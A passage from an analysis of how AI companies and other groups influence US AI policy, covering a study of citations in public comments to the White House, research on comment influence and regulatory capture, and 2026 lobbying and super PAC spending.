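That left 2,664 comments, and Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted the citations from them. To check its accuracy, four people first marked the citations in the same six comments and mostly agreed on where they were. The team then marked the citations in another 101 documents. Measured against these, about 80% of the citations Gemini returned were correct, and it found between 81% and 90% of those the team had marked, depending on the type of citation.

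The researchers sorted the sources with fixed rules and used another model, Claude Opus 5, for citations the rules couldn't classify. They checked 623 of Claude's answers by hand and found three mistakes. The extraction step is weaker. If Gemini missed more citations from some kinds of commenter than from others, the comparison would be distorted. This can't be ruled out, because accuracy was reported by kind of citation rather than by kind of commenter.

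A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. The table shows how other commenters compared at equal length, with business as 1.

| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.2* |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8* |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1* | 3.3 |
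| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

*Too close to business, given the uncertainty, to count as a difference.

Tran and colleagues found that companies' comments contained less technical material than other people's, the opposite of what one would expect if companies were trying to overwhelm officials with it. They therefore doubt that comments alone give industry control of the information that officials see. Businesses also didn't stand out for citing their own work, though the researchers had expected them to. About 56% of the 779 commenters in that part of the study cited themselves at least once, and 38 commenters made about 55% of all the self-citations. Those 38 were thirteen civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

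In the paper's figures, universities cited their own research far more than businesses did, in about 40% of the research they cited against 16% for businesses. This is hard to reconcile with the statement in its discussion section that business commenters "most often refer to their own research". When businesses did cite their own research, 64% of it had not yet been peer reviewed, against 39% for universities, though that comparison includes only 117 business citations.

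The study excluded short comments, which made up three-quarters of the file and were mostly letters from individuals. Restoring them would probably barely change the gap between businesses and universities, since a letter of a few paragraphs seldom has a reference list. But without them the study mostly describes organisations, and it can't show whether thousands of short objections have influence because there are so many of them.

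Private channels matter more than public comments. The edits that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google jointly made to the draft testing framework do not appear in any docket. Tran and colleagues accept that industry has an "enormous advantage" in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony, so their doubt about its influence applies only to public comments. A company that can explain its model to an official in person has less need to do so in a public letter.

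Counting citations also misses information that only the commenter has. In 2025, Anthropic gave OSTP information about its newest model and biological weapons that officials could hardly have found in a journal, and that may have mattered more to them than citations. A developer can therefore have a large advantage in information and still cite very little. The business category is also broad, with 709 comments from companies of every kind, and frontier developers can have written only a small share of them.

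Trade associations, many of which represent businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses themselves. Tran and colleagues suggest that a company writes an informal letter and leaves the legal citations to its association. Some of industry's evidence is therefore counted under trade associations rather than businesses.

### What comments change in federal rules

Political scientists have studied influence on binding rules for much longer than they have studied AI policy. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed over 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them. It found that business commenters had important influence over the final rules and other commenters did not. Business influence was stronger when a larger share of the comments came from business. *Sweet-talking the fourth branch* (Susan Webb Yackee, 2006), a study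 of 1,444 comments on 40 rules, found that interest groups' comments often changed the content of rules.

The evidence since then is mixed. Tran and colleagues note that earlier studies had found little sign of disproportionate business influence, and that computer analyses of large numbers of comments find at best weak links between what commenters request and what final rules contain. They also describe a 2026 study by Alexander Love of 854 rules that agencies issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the times that agencies cited a comment, they left the binding text unchanged. They often cited comments that they went on to reject, especially ones from well-resourced groups. Love's explanation is that officials answer these groups to build a record that will stand up in court, and otherwise do as they planned.

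If Love is right, a reply from an agency is poor evidence of influence. The remaining third doesn't prove influence either, because an agency can cite a comment in support of a change it was going to make anyway. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?*, a study of economically important rules, is consistent with this view. It found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, much more often than requests to change the substance. Comments on a rule's legal basis got the most detailed replies but rarely changed the policy.

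Research on the SEC, the stock-market regulator, suggests that comparing texts may miss successful efforts to get a provision dropped, because the final rule doesn't show the provision or who objected to it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?* reports that companies had an edge of only about 1.2 percentage points on provisions the SEC adopted, and did worse than others on those it dropped. Small investors' views matched the dropped provisions better, by about 7 points. This is likely because an agency facing strong objections often finds it easier to drop a provision than to rewrite it.

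Mass campaigns seem to have little direct effect. Tran and colleagues left out form letters partly because earlier research had found that such comments hardly influence final rules. A campaign might still work indirectly, by getting members of Congress to pressure an agency. *Policy Influence*, a study by Devin Judge-Lord, is designed to test this. This indirect route may be relevant to the thousands of people who wrote to OSTP about copyright in 2025. The Action Plan didn't mention their concern, but Senator Blackburn's draft bill of March 2026 differed from the White House on copyright. She could easily have heard the same complaints elsewhere.

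The most relevant finding for the White House concerns its budget office, which reviews important rules before agencies issue them. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) examined more than 1,500 rules that went through this review and found that rules were more likely to change when interest groups lobbied the office. They expected lobbying to work best when groups agreed with one another, which would be a reason to take the three developers' joint edits seriously. But groups may choose to lobby on rules that officials are already inclined to change, and statistical corrections can only partly account for this.

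Results on binding rules may not carry over to requests for information and executive orders, where officials have no duty to answer comments:

- A researcher can compare a proposed rule with the final one, but seldom has an earlier draft of a White House plan or order.
- Without the threat of a lawsuit, legal and technical detail gives a commenter less leverage.
- The President's own staff write most orders. They may have firmer political aims than the career officials who write many rules, or be easier for a chief executive to reach by telephone.

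These differences could make business influence over White House AI policy greater or smaller than it was over the rules that the Yackees studied. Officials with firm aims may be harder for anyone to influence, but the lack of formal steps may help whoever has private access.

Even for rules, the older results may be going out of date. *Access Denied* (Minovi and Choiniere, 2025) examined roughly 600 final rules that six science agencies issued in the first six months of Trump's second term. The agencies skipped the public comment period for 182 of them, about 30%, so public comments could not influence those rules.

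### Whether companies have captured AI policy

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of regulatory capture in 1971, writing that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry". He mainly had in mind established companies that want strict rules to keep out competitors. Later writers added companies that get rules that are too weak. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists conditions that make capture more likely: fast technical change, an industry that knows more than its regulators, and resources in a few hands. Frontier AI meets all of these conditions, though they don't make capture certain.

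Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), use a stricter definition of regulatory capture, under which a policy must both go against the public interest and result from industry influence. This excludes bad policies that officials thought of by themselves and good policies that companies lobbied for.

They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities, think tanks and campaign groups. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most did not believe that industry had captured American AI policy, though many were concerned about how much influence it had. They usually feared weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors. These were the channels of influence they mentioned most:

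| Channel | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by promoting voluntary standards or the idea of a race with China | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings | 13 |
| Funding and influencing academic research | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials get | 9 |
| The status of technical experts and chief executives | 7 |
| Influencing the media | 7 |

Only one expert mentioned flooding officials with information, the tactic that would be easiest to see in a docket. That fits what Tran and colleagues found.

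The table shows how many interviews a channel came up in, not how well it works. The researchers showed interviewees a list of mechanisms before asking which ones mattered, and this may have prompted some of the answers. They chose experts partly through their own contacts and interviewed them before Trump's second term. One expert thought that developers weren't yet using regulation to protect their market position because they hadn't managed to commercialise their products, which they have since done.

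The first part of the definition is harder to apply. The experts named 14 goals for AI regulation, including innovation, privacy and preventing harm, and a policy can serve one goal while damaging another. An observer with no view of how strict the rules should be could describe almost any request from OpenAI as an attempt at capture, including both its support for licences in 2023 and its call for voluntary tests in 2025.

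Trump's order of June 2026 raises the same difficulty. The reports that Zuckerberg, Musk and Sacks spoke to Trump just before the cancelled signing are fairly good evidence for the second part of the definition, influence, but don't help establish the first. People who think the government needed 90 days to test a model will see the later cut to 30 as a harmful concession, while people who think the longer period would have kept useful security tools from defenders will see it as an improvement.

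In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are much more confident that there is a problem, and describe AI companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* summarises their examples, which include lobbying, retaliation against whistleblowers and researchers, political donations, former policymakers who go to work for AI companies, and officials who own shares in companies they regulate. These examples show that companies have ways to influence policy, but to find out how often companies succeed in changing it, researchers would also have to count failed attempts.

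Groups other than AI companies could also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers, media companies and other organised groups, which might press a central regulator to protect them from it. The paper uses this as an argument against having such a regulator. The warning is fair, but special interests could capture private bodies too, including the industry-funded one that Google proposed.

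### Lobbying and election money

Some AI developers have quickly increased their federal lobbying. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* reports, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic spent $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, nearly three times as much as before, and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, nearly twice as much. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly their usual amounts. In the second quarter, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent a record $3.17 million, and Anthropic passed Nvidia, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026).

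Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). That total includes lobbying on subjects other than AI, such as social media. The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that lobbying spending rose sharply across major AI companies that quarter, as they faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation.

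Safety groups that employ lobbyists file the same kind of report, but these tallies cover only companies. The closest comparison is a Public Citizen count, cited by Wei and colleagues, in which industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. The other 15% would include any lobbyists hired by safety groups, along with those hired by everyone else outside industry.

Much more money went into the November 2026 elections. Most of it passed through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors. It lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the donors. The two companies disagree about state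 laws and about whether the government should be able to block a release, so the total doesn't represent support for a single policy.

Two networks dominated. Leading the Future got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and from investors in the company. Its main rival, Public First, supports regulation. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis of campaign records for The Intercept, found the networks changing tactics as both parties' voters turned against AI. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) relays the main figures:

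- The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, where parties choose their candidates.
- Of that, $21.3 million went on one candidate, Alex Bores, the state legislator behind New York's RAISE Act. Some of it supported Bores and some opposed him.
- Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October and still had $34 million in cash.
- Only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races.
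- Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware. A watchdog group alleges that this broke the disclosure rules.

Bores lost the primary in June, but said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". In November the super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed also lost, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First, which had an obvious interest in saying so, called this "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Candidates win and lose for many reasons, so neither Bores's defeat nor the Republicans' is good evidence about what voters think of AI regulation.

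Lobbying spending shows how much a company cares about policy and when it starts to care more, but it is a poor guide to what the company gets. Anthropic outspent Nvidia in the second quarter of 2026, yet the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two newest models that same quarter. Companies may also spend most when they expect to lose, so a jump in lobbying can be a response to the threat of regulation rather than a sign of growing power. Some of the most effective contacts may add almost nothing to a company's lobbying bill, such as Zuckerberg's reported pitch for the accord at a state dinner.

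Election spending also influences the White House only indirectly. Trump wasn't on the ballot in 2026, and the super PACs were trying to influence who sits in Congress, where the administration still needed votes for its request to override state AI laws. The prospect of spending can also influence legislators. One who saw $21.3 million go into a single primary may decide to stay away from AI bills, and no campaign record would show that decision. After the November results, legislators may be less worried about becoming the next target.
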